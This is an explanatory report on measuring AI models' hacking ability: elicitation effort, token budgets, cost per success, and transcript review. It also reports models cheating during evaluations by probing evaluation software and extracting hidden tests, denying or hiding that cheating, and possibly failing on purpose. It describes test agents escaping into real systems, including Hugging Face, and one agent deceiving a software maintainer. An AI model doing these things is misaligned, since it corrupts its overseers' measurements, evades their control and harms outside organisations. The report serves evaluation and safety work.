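Most criminals will not spend 500 hours building an agent, and they cannot get a developer to give them a version of its model that never refuses. A score obtained with such an agent and model may therefore be a poor guide to what criminals will do next month. A minister who reads that a model "can break into a company network" may think that any customer could make it do so. A developer might also restrict a useful tool because of an ability that few people could bring out.

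The objection is right about what an ordinary attacker can do now, but it doesn't justify eliciting less when deciding whether a model is safe to release. Released models stay in use while the software around them improves, and attackers do not each have to build that software. CAI's developers describe their agent as open, so other people can benefit from their 500 hours of work. Sometimes less work is enough. Imperturbable's developer spent 17 hours adapting existing tools and rewriting instructions, mostly to stop the model from guessing flags, make it inspect each task before choosing a strategy, and steer it towards tools that were easier for it to use. His agent solved 19 of 20 challenges, as many as CAI. CAI's extra work may have mattered more in Cyber Apocalypse, but Imperturbable did not enter, so we can't compare them there.

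Capable attackers also tune their agents. A state-backed group or a large criminal gang can pay engineers to spend months tuning an agent for a particular target. Testers have to cover many kinds of attack in a few weeks, so they may well get less out of the model on that target than the attacker does.

Testers should match the amount of elicitation to the attacker in the threat model. For a beginner, AISI has suggested taking prompts from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and AI systems. For a well-funded group, testers should use the best scaffold they can build, and add fine-tuning if the group could obtain the model's parameters. In a framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer promises to match elicitation to the resources of the attackers it considers. The reviewers wanted more detail on the resources it assumed. Reporting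 a score for each level of effort would address this better than a single number, because readers could see what an ordinary customer can do today and what others may be able to do later.

### Judging a reported failure

Developers rarely publish enough to show how hard they tried. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found no full account of elicitation in any of the reports it examined, including those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. It looked only at chemical and biological tests, but readers of hacking tests need the same information. A reported failure is good evidence of inability if the answer to most of these questions is yes:

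- Did the testers use a version that does not refuse, or count the runs that ended in refusals?
- Did they read the failed transcripts and explain what went wrong?
- Did a person or another model solve the task with the same tools, so that a broken test is an unlikely explanation?
- Did they try more than one scaffold, including the best one publicly available?
- Did they allow several tries and a generous token budget, and state both?
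- Did they score the agent on tasks they had not used to improve it?
- Had the score stopped rising by the time they stopped working on the agent?
- Did they state how many hours they spent, and did an outside team with similar access also fail to do better?

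## How much computing to allow each attempt

A token limit that was generous for last year's model may stop this year's model in the middle of an attack. The model then fails even if it has good tools and instructions, and the tester may mistake the lack of tokens for a lack of skill. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. Testers usually measure it in tokens, but some use dollars or turns, where a turn is one reply from the model plus the result of any command in it.

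### From a score to a curve

Suppose a tester gives an agent five attempts at the recipe site, with up to 10 million tokens for each. The agent finds the flag after 400,000 tokens in one attempt, 1.5 million in another and 6 million in a third, and fails in the other two. The tester reports a success rate of 60%. The same model would have scored 40% with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 20% with a limit of 500,000.

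AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses the term capability curve for the success rate at every budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, calculate it as

S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t).

Here N is the number of attempts, sᵢ is 1 if attempt i ever succeeds and 0 otherwise, and κᵢ is the number of tokens the attempt had used when it succeeded. The last factor is 1 if κᵢ is within the budget t and 0 otherwise. The curve never falls as the budget grows, because a success within 2 million tokens is also a success within 10 million.

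If the curve is still rising when the tester stops, the score is a lower bound, because some of the failed attempts might have succeeded with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining slope by dividing the gain between half the limit and the full limit by log₁₀ 2, which gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. A rise from 57% at 25 million tokens to 60% at 50 million is 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. They treat anything below 1 point as flat.

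A flat curve is better evidence that the model has reached its limit, but a scaffold with a poor memory can also flatten it. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues therefore had the model summarise its older history whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. A cap on turns or working time can also end attempts long before the tokens run out.

### One long attempt or many short ones

A tester with 50 million tokens for a challenge can use them all in one attempt (serial scaling) or divide them among ten attempts of 5 million each (parallel scaling). A long attempt gives the agent room to explore and to notice and fix its mistakes. Fresh attempts help when the agent does not recover from a bad start.

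Short attempts cannot always replace a long one. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, found that a model needs a fairly similar number of tokens each time it solves a given task. If a challenge nearly always takes about 8 million tokens, ten attempts of 5 million will probably all fail, while one attempt of 50 million may well succeed. The formula for at least one success in k attempts does not help here, because the success rate of each short attempt is close to zero.

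McFadyen and colleagues compared spending a fixed budget on one long attempt with splitting it among several short ones, using five benchmarks outside hacking. Ten short attempts beat one long attempt by 18.9 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. On TerminalBench, where an agent works at a computer's command line, the advantage was only 6.3 points and appeared only once the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. The researchers did not run this comparison on hacking tasks, but those probably behave more like TerminalBench than like an exam, since the agent has to build on what it has already done to a machine.

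*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving, but each eventually reached a point after which starting over helped more than continuing. Testers who don't know where that point is for a new model should try more than one way of dividing the budget among attempts.

### The study of March 2026

Until late 2025, testers had little reason to run very long attempts. Models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so their scores levelled off early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with Irregular in March 2026, reported that this had changed. AISI and Irregular each used part of their private test sets to compare models released before November 2025 with models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed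 1,000 turns. Both condensed the agents' older history so the agents could keep working.

Success rates rose with the token budget for all the models, and the newer ones gained more at the high end. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These were harder tasks, which matter most to a developer checking whether a model is close to a threshold.

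AISI's success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain took more tokens than the last. If each doubling adds four points, a rise from 40% to 60% takes five doublings, or 32 times as many tokens. Single attempts were still affordable, costing AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost per attempt ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to as much as $20 on most hard ones, and close to $100 on a few. At $10 an attempt, running 70 tasks five times each would cost $3,500 for one model.

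AISI acknowledged that the results might not hold outside hacking. It also could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model, though models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used a large budget. There were enough attempts to show that success rises with the budget, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

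The follow-up that AISI published in July 2026 offers an explanation for the late successes. For each of 78 CTF tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI's researchers found the fewest tokens that any agent had needed for a success and compared this with the time a skilled person would take. The relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens ≈ c × (human time)ᵃ, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0,

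where c is a constant. If a task takes a person ten times as long, an agent needs between five and ten times as many tokens. As a rule of thumb, AISI gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. These round numbers are rough. An exponent of 1.0 would multiply the tokens by 60 between a minute and an hour, while going from thousands to millions multiplies them by at least 100.

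The fitted exponent may also be too low, because the comparison can include only tasks that some agent solved. It leaves out any task that needed more tokens than the testers allowed, and those tasks are likely to be among the longest. Individual tasks also varied considerably around the trend.

With a fixed token budget, an agent runs out on the longest tasks first. This affected AISI's estimates of time horizons at an 80% success rate, which for the best models were roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The upward trend among models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so AISI's estimate of how fast hacking ability is growing depends partly on the budget.

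The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it probably extends beyond any task the models attempted. In May the longest task in AISI's suite took a person about 12 hours. The horizon also grew only sevenfold with twenty times the tokens, while the power law suggests it should have grown at least twentyfold if a shortage of tokens were the only thing stopping the models. The two need not match, because the power law describes the fewest tokens needed for one success on each task, and the horizon requires success four times in five. Still, the difference suggests that the models' skill or reliability was also limiting them at 50 million tokens.

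A model may use many tokens on a long task because the task is big, not because the model is struggling. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this situation from one that looks the same on a graph, in which the agent uses more and more tokens for smaller and smaller improvements. When the task is simply bigger, the agent needs more tokens for the same reason that a person would need more hours, and its cost stays at about the same fraction of the person's wages. AISI's exponent of 1.0 or less fits this description. A gang attacking a larger network would pay more for tokens, but it would also pay a human hacker more, so the size of the bill is no reason to think that the attack is impractical.

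### Do newer models use the tokens better?

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on 71 of the institute's CTF tasks. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Every model's success rate was still rising at the limit. But the study counted a rate as rising if its slope was above 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. Two successes among a model's 355 attempts would be enough to meet that threshold if they came in the second half of the token range. The result therefore shows that 50 million tokens did not exhaust what the models could do, but it does not show that every model had much left to gain.

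The researchers then divided progress between generations into three parts:

- reach, the share of tasks a model solves in at least two of its five attempts
- reliability, how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach
- efficiency, how few tokens it needs for them

On the CTF tasks, newer models were better in all three respects, and the gains in reach and reliability were larger on harder tasks. A tester who keeps an old budget will therefore tend to miss progress on the tasks that matter most. But AISI notes that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

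The test conditions favoured long attempts, because the agents learned whether they had completed the task and could keep trying if they had not. This is fairly realistic for hacking, since an attacker who tries a stolen password finds out at once whether it works. Longer attempts may help much less on tasks without such a check. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, raising the limit from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. But an easy check does not guarantee a large gain. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, where agents can run their code, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens also added only 0.3 points.

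### Models that gained little

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that extra tokens barely helped one model. Government bodies from the UK, the European Union and Australia ran two unnamed open models, E and F, on Cybench and InterCode-CTF. They gave each model ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then tried a limit of 5 million.

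Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the limit barely changed its score. The testers also calculated what it would have scored at smaller limits, and found that returns began to diminish before 1 million tokens. Elsewhere in the exercise, Model E often got stuck, issuing exactly the same command at least three times in a row in 28.9% of the attempts they examined. Model F seldom ran out of tokens because it usually gave up first.

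The share of failures that end at the limit is therefore a poor guide to whether the limit is too low, because a model stuck repeating itself will use up any budget. The slope of the curve is more informative, and Model E's curve was nearly flat. Neither model had a budget anywhere near AISI's 50 million tokens, so the exercise does not rule out successes at larger budgets, though nothing in the curve suggests them.

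Faulty tasks can also flatten a curve. On InterCode-CTF, an automated review of the transcripts found failed internet connections in almost all of the roughly 40 tasks that the models usually failed. If a task needs a file that the agent cannot download, the agent will fail no matter how many tokens it can use.

More recent models also differ in how much they gain from more computing. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave most models up to $2.10 per attempt on Cybench and ran three attempts at each of 39 challenges. From the same records, they then counted only the successes that had cost at most $0.80.

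| Model | Success rate at $0.80 | Success rate with full budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 0.0 |

The small gains have different causes. GPT-5.5 had solved nearly everything for less than $0.80, so it had little room to improve on this benchmark. DeepSeek V4-Pro showed no gain because its full budget was only $0.75, which ruled out any recorded success costing more than $0.80. Kassianik and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that the model cannot benefit from a larger budget. Testers can use the records of an attempt to work out results for a smaller budget, but not for a larger one.

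Cutting off a single long run at several points after the fact is not always equivalent to doing separate runs with different budgets. A person who expects to work for a week plans differently from one who has a day, and METR points out that an agent may do the same. METR recommends telling agents how much computing they may use. Kassianik and colleagues did not tell theirs, so the agents could not hurry under a tight limit or plan for a generous one.

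Researchers also disagree about whether newer models gain more from each extra token. AISI found that they do, at least in hacking. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found no consistent trend in the rate of gain. In its data, models from every release period eventually levelled off, but the largest useful budget grew over time. Under either finding, testers have to raise the limit as models improve, because a budget large enough for one generation may be too small for the next.

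### Cost per success

A larger budget reveals more ability, but an attacker also cares about the price. Irregular proposes a measure for this in *When Success Rates Mislead*:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes.

The average cost of a success is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. In one of Irregular's examples, a model exploited a misused encryption method in 1.7% of its attempts. Each attempt cost $3.81 on average, so a success cost $224. In another, the model had to move from machine to machine and exploit a published flaw. It succeeded 4.16% of the time at $40.18 per attempt, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that testers should treat such challenges as practically solved, since many criminals could afford these sums.

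Cost per success is the right measure for an attacker who can retry freely, but not for a spy agency with a single well-guarded target. It is also uncertain when based on very few successes. Suppose a success rate of 1.7% came from one success in 59 attempts. The exact 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.04% to 9%, so at $3.81 per attempt, the cost per success could be anywhere from $42 to almost $9,000.

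The token budget with the lowest cost per success is usually not the one that reveals the most ability. AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. An attempt with 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10, so one with 2 million would cost about $0.40 if cost is proportional to tokens. Each success would then cost about $8 with the smaller budget ($0.40 ÷ 0.05) and $33 with the larger one ($10 ÷ 0.30). A tester who chose the smaller budget would report a success rate of 5% for a model that can reach 30%.

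Whether an attacker should also prefer the cheaper budget depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. For $10, he can buy 25 short attempts. If each has a 5% chance against his target, he has a 72% chance of at least one success, which is far higher than his chance with a single long attempt. But if short attempts succeed only on a few easy tasks, he needs long ones for the rest.

DeepSeek V4-Flash's costs show the same trade-off. Kassianik and colleagues report that it cost $1.03 per solved challenge with a cap of $0.80 and $1.45 with a cap of $2.10. They divide the cost of three attempts at every challenge by the average number solved in one round, so the cost per successful attempt is about a third of these amounts. Raising the cap made successes about 40% more expensive on average but added twelve that the lower cap would have missed.

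AISI and Irregular suggest finding the token budget per attempt that gives the lowest cost per success. With too few tokens, hardly any attempts succeed, and with too many, the tester keeps paying for attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success is a good estimate of what an economical attacker would pay for tasks the model can already do fairly cheaply. But the budget that achieves it is a poor limit for testing whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the hardest tasks may need many times as much.

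Refusals can also distort the cost per solved challenge. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest in the main comparison by Kassianik and colleagues, $0.42, because it refused 106 of its 117 attempts and the refusals cost almost nothing. It solved only 9.4% of the challenges. After the researchers' account passed OpenAI's verification check, Sol solved 87.2%, though other conditions may have changed between the runs.

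### Choosing and reporting a budget

The budget for each attempt, like the rest of elicitation, should match what the attacker in the threat model would spend. If a gang would pay $1,000 to get into a hospital, a test that spends at most $2 per challenge provides little reassurance. Testers should also allow for falling prices and for attackers with more efficient agents. They should report token counts along with dollars so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

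A sensible first step is to run a few of the hardest tasks with a very large budget. If the agent is still solving tasks near the limit, the tester raises the limit and tries again. If the success rate levels off, she reads some transcripts from late in the runs to check that the agent was still making real attempts and that its memory and tools were working. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" in a similar way, by checking whether more computing would let a model solve new tasks. If the money runs out before the success rate levels off, the tester can still publish the score, but only as a lower bound.

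Short runs are a reasonable way to notice that a model is stronger than the last one. Jorgensen and colleagues found that a statistical model fitted to 20 runs, each stopped at 1 million tokens, could distinguish successive generations of AI models. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run. But new models also solved new tasks that were hard to predict, so short runs are a poor way to show that a model cannot do something.

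For unsolved tasks, Irregular asks testers to state how much they spent before stopping. The number of attempts matters as much as the total spent. After ten failed attempts at $10 each, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, so testers can conclude only that a success probably costs more than about $39 on average.

A published score should come with the curve of score against budget, or at least the scores at half the limit and at the full limit. Readers also need to know whether the token count includes text the model reads as well as text it writes, how the scaffold handled earlier history, what other limits applied, and whether the agent was told when an answer was wrong. To compare a new model with an older one, testers should run both under the same conditions across the same wide range of budgets.

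## Checking that a score means what it seems to mean

A score does not show how an agent got each flag or why it missed the others, so testers can be wrong about the model even if they give the agent a large budget and publish the whole curve. They also have to look at what the agent did.

### Errors in both directions

A score is too high if the agent earned credit without using the skill under test. It may have cheated, repeated a solution it saw in training, or started from an easier position than the testers intended, as the agents in Zero Energy did because of the router error. Scores can also be too low, because agents sometimes fail for reasons other than a lack of skill, such as an impossible task, a crashed tool or a refusal.

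A model might also fail a test on purpose, and Anthropic does not rule out strong covert capabilities in its models. Repeating the test would not reveal an ability that the model withheld every time, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability when testers cannot rule out deliberate failure.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total score and still mislead readers about a model's skills. Suppose a model gets 40 flags in 100 attempts, but eight of the flags came from cheating on expert tasks, and eight of the failures were refusals to attack websites it could have broken into. The total is right by luck, but the model appears to have expert skills it lacks and to be worse at attacking websites than it is.

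Testers therefore need to check successes for cheating as carefully as they check failures for faults in the testing. Looking for cheating can only lower a score and looking for faults can only raise it, so a developer in a hurry to release a model has a reason to look harder for cheating.

### How often models cheated in AISI's tests

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The label does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. AISI had told none of the models to cheat, but all five tried. The Decoder gives the rates from AISI's charts:

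| Model | Attempts in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Some models tried more than one of these in a single attempt. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that counted cases may have missed some.

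These are rates of attempted cheating, and many attempts fail. Even if all 67 of GPT-5.4's attempts had produced a flag it could not have found honestly, and nobody had noticed, its average success rate would have been 14 points too high. That would be a serious error, but it would not make a weak model look strong. The error could be much more serious on the hardest tasks, where a model has few honest successes and a handful of cheats could make it look like an expert.

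AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and it thinks the details of training matter more. The study covered five models from two developers, so it could have missed a moderate trend. The order of the three OpenAI models may also be due to chance, since the exact 95% interval for GPT-5.4 alone runs from about 11% to 18%.

Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable way to find out. When AISI asked, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often described a forbidden action as allowed, though AISI thinks they may sometimes have misunderstood the rules.

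The chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, is not much better. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes, wrote none for the action concerned in 87% of its cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Such a passage is good evidence of cheating, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the model did not cheat.

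In a hacking test, cheating can be evidence of hacking ability. AISI set a task that was impossible because of a mistake in its setup, and the agent tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems from outside, setting off a security alert. AISI believes the attempt could have worked against less secure systems. A tester who recorded only a failed task would miss the most alarming part of the run. It makes more sense to give no credit for the task and report the cheating and the skill it required separately.

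### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks at a 50% success rate. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In some attempts Sol obtained information about a task's hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which Sol cheated.

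| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

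Suppose, for example, that an agent attempts a long task ten times, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheats. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 50% if the tester leaves them out. The tester wants to know how often the agent would have succeeded without cheating. That could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, because nobody knows how the four cheating attempts would otherwise have ended.

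Excluding attempts in which the agent cheated can bias the score. If an agent cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts are the ones that were going well, and the score comes out too high. Exclusion also left METR with no attempts on several of its long tasks, which matter most for estimating a long time horizon.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement is reasonable, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own figures, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

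When an agent has exploited a loophole, the tester has to close it, state the rules more clearly and run the task again, because a better statistical formula cannot show what the agent would have done without the shortcut. Clearer rules alone may help, since METR believes the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat.

### How testers review transcripts

The transcript of one attempt can fill dozens of pages, and a full evaluation produces thousands of attempts, so people cannot read everything. AISI described how it handled this in a case study of 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 CTF tasks ten times.

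Reviewers begin by reading a small sample of attempts to learn what can go wrong. AISI's staff chose failed attempts at ten tasks because they were looking for faults that had lowered the scores. A reviewer who suspects cheating would sample successes instead, starting with hard tasks that the agent solved unusually fast. The sample should include attempts by every model, because each may fail differently. In AISI's sample, one model kept switching between approaches, another repeated itself, and two became long-winded and incoherent.

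Next, a program counts simple features of all the transcripts, such as their length and how often the agent used each tool. These counts exposed a serious fault with one model, which AISI anonymised as B4. About 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically entered these apologies in the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve tasks that the model had not attempted.

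Refusals can lower a score considerably. If a model refuses in 30% of runs and finds the flag in 14% of all runs, it succeeded in 20% of the runs in which it tried. But the tester cannot simply report 20% as the corrected score, because the model may have refused more often on hard tasks or on one type of attack.

Another language model then reads the transcripts for problems that simple counts cannot detect. AISI gave its reader model one message at a time and asked whether the message contained a particular statement, such as that the task could not be solved with the information provided. This worked more reliably than giving it whole transcripts. In 20% to 60% of the messages in individual transcripts, three of the tested models claimed that the task was impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do. These models had stopped working on the task without refusing outright.

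Checking 90 failed transcripts for one such statement cost AISI about £30. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100 per statement, though the total would probably be lower because successful attempts tend to be shorter.

For its later study of cheating, AISI used a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and actions in sequence, because a command that is harmless in one task may break the rules of another. The monitor labels the attempt as a whole and any actions that look like cheating. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases of cheating it missed by running it on cases that people had already identified.

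Finally, a person reads the passages that the automated reader marked and decides whether the agent broke the task's rules and, if so, whether it got the flag that way. If an agent tries a forbidden shortcut, fails, and then solves the task within the rules, its success is still evidence of skill.

She also needs to read some transcripts that the reader did not flag. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 attempts involve cheating, and that the reader catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the honest attempts. It flags 125 attempts, including 45 false alarms. If she reads only those 125, she will clear the 45 but miss the 20 cheating attempts that the reader did not flag. If she also reads a random 100 of the other 875 and finds no cheating, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of cheating among unflagged attempts is about 3%, so up to 26 of them could still involve cheating. AISI spot-checked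 both positive and negative results in its case study, but acknowledged that a statistical check would have been better.

AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. Reviewers could still have missed cheating they didn't recognise, and AISI expects more capable models to find methods that are harder to spot. It also worries that faster releases will leave testers too little time for the review. Some of the work can be automated, and AISI has released two tools for transcript analysis, Inspect Scout and Transect.

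Testers should keep old transcripts so that they can search them again if they later learn of a problem that nobody was looking for at the time. CAISI built an AI tool to search the records of its past evaluations for cheating. Testers should also publish what their checks found, as AISI recommends, so that readers can tell which scores passed a check for errors and which ones nobody checked.

### When tests reached real systems

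In the summer of 2026, several developers and testers disclosed that agents in hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. The incidents had different causes.

In July, OpenAI models escaped and broke into Hugging Face. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, and a more capable unreleased model, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents.

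AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not have to escape. It ran one challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

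Anthropic's models reached real systems during tests because of a mistake. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was online. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs and at first disclosed three cases, affecting three organisations. SC Media reports that at least two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Anthropic now counts four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner.

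OpenAI had a similar case in a test run with Irregular. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a real website that, according to OpenAI, the model believed was part of the simulation. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to the same fault in one scenario.

To check for incidents it had missed, Anthropic searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of Claude's reliability as a reviewer. A reviewer that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the known incidents may be the easiest to recognise.

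These incidents also cast doubt on the scores from the affected tests. If testers are mistaken about what an agent can reach, they do not know which task it was solving or what help it had. In AISI's runs, one agent also left public messages and materials that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. Formulas such as the exact binomial interval assume independent runs.

Some of AISI's runs also show how a fault that should lower a score can lead to cheating. A mistake in the instructions gave the agents the false impression that they could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, although some agents broke them even with correct instructions.

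### What testers changed

The agents' unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. On 28 July, its general security systems detected unusual data leaving the network, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes before resuming them. It would control internet access more tightly, monitor runs in real time so that it could block out-of-scope actions, and reconsider the design of its tests. The design work included checking that the instructions are correct and that an agent can solve the task by the intended route, which should make the scores more accurate and the tests safer. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that AISI had made all three changes with support from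 the NCSC and could resume most of its evaluations. AISI described this as one phase of continuing work.

Internet access used to be the default in AISI's cyber ranges, and staff must now justify it each time. AISI (2026) has also investigated how Mythos 5's failure to respect its limits contributed to the incident, but it holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This is the right priority for hacking tests in particular, since testers often run the models without safeguards.

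Irregular fixed the faulty scenario, notified the people affected, and has since described further work to document its setups and recheck its environments. According to Paubox, a company that sells secure email, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access and when a run has to stop.

SC Media's commentary argues that customers also need a record of the exact configuration used in each run. If a tester discovers a fault three months later, it can use the record to tell each customer whether the fault affected their results. The record would also help correct old scores. Without it, a developer that based a release decision on the test could not know whether to repeat the test.

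### What a closed network costs

Real attackers use the internet. An agent tested without internet access may fail because it lacks a program that any criminal could easily get, and its score will then understate the danger. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* describes a choice between hiding risks in a closed environment and passing them on to outsiders through an open one.

A closed network also removes an important source of error, because an agent without internet access cannot search for a published solution. Testers lose little by disconnecting the agent for a self-contained challenge such as the recipe site, if they install the tools it needs. They lose more in a long attack on varied software, because they cannot predict everything the agent will need to look up.

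Testers can replace some of what a model would otherwise find online by copying useful tools and documentation onto a server inside the test network. A read-only copy is safer than access to a list of approved websites, because a site that offers useful tools may also let visitors post messages or upload files. The copy will always be incomplete, especially on the newest flaws.

*Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how Google tested a Chrome assistant that does errands on the web. The test used thousands of imitation websites that appeared at the real sites' addresses, while software inside the test environment intercepted every connection. The engineers kept the real addresses because an agent that notices it is in a test may behave differently. An agent trained to look for weaknesses in networks might recognize the imitation sooner than this assistant would.

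It is also hard to tell whether an agent has noticed that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a safety group with early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without mentioning it.

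Diario TI relays a proposal to increase agents' access in stages. Agents would start in simulated networks, then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. They would reach outside systems only in exceptional cases, with human approval, and only if those systems were on an explicit list. Testers could run the same tasks at the first two stages and compare the scores. If the scores barely differ, the simulation is good enough for those tasks, but if they rise sharply at the second stage, the simulation score is only a lower bound on the agent's ability.

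## Automated red teaming: using models to search for dangerous behaviour

Hacking exercises test for harms that somebody has already imagined. OpenAI did not learn that its models would attack an outside company until they broke into Hugging Face. Automated red teaming is an attempt to find such behaviour sooner by using AI models to generate, run and judge large numbers of probes of another model.

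### Three activities with one name

Red teaming began in the 1960s with American military simulations meant to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). In AI the term has become very broad. *STAR* (2024), a paper on probing language models, adopts the Frontier Model Forum's definition, which covers the search for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". A reader who learns only that a developer "red-teamed" its model therefore cannot tell which of these three the developer searched for.

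A developer that reports automated red teaming may have searched the model for unknown abilities or behaviour, tested its safeguards by trying to get help it should refuse to give, or used it to attack a network, as AISI does in its cyber ranges. If the search finds nothing, the model may be harmless. If the safeguard test finds nothing, the refusals may be strong, but the model could still be very dangerous without them.

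### How the search works

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its coding assistant will use access that nobody gave it. One model, the prober, writes a scenario in which a user asks the assistant to repair a recipe site's search box. One of the site's files contains a password for the company's payroll server. The target assistant repairs the box and ignores the password. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores the assistant 1 out of 10 for overstepping. The prober then tries a scenario in which the assistant needs a file from the payroll server to finish the repair. This time the assistant logs in, and the judge scores it 8. The prober writes twenty variations on the second scenario, changing who makes the request and whether the rules forbid using the password. After a few hundred rounds, the developer's staff read the transcripts with the highest scores.

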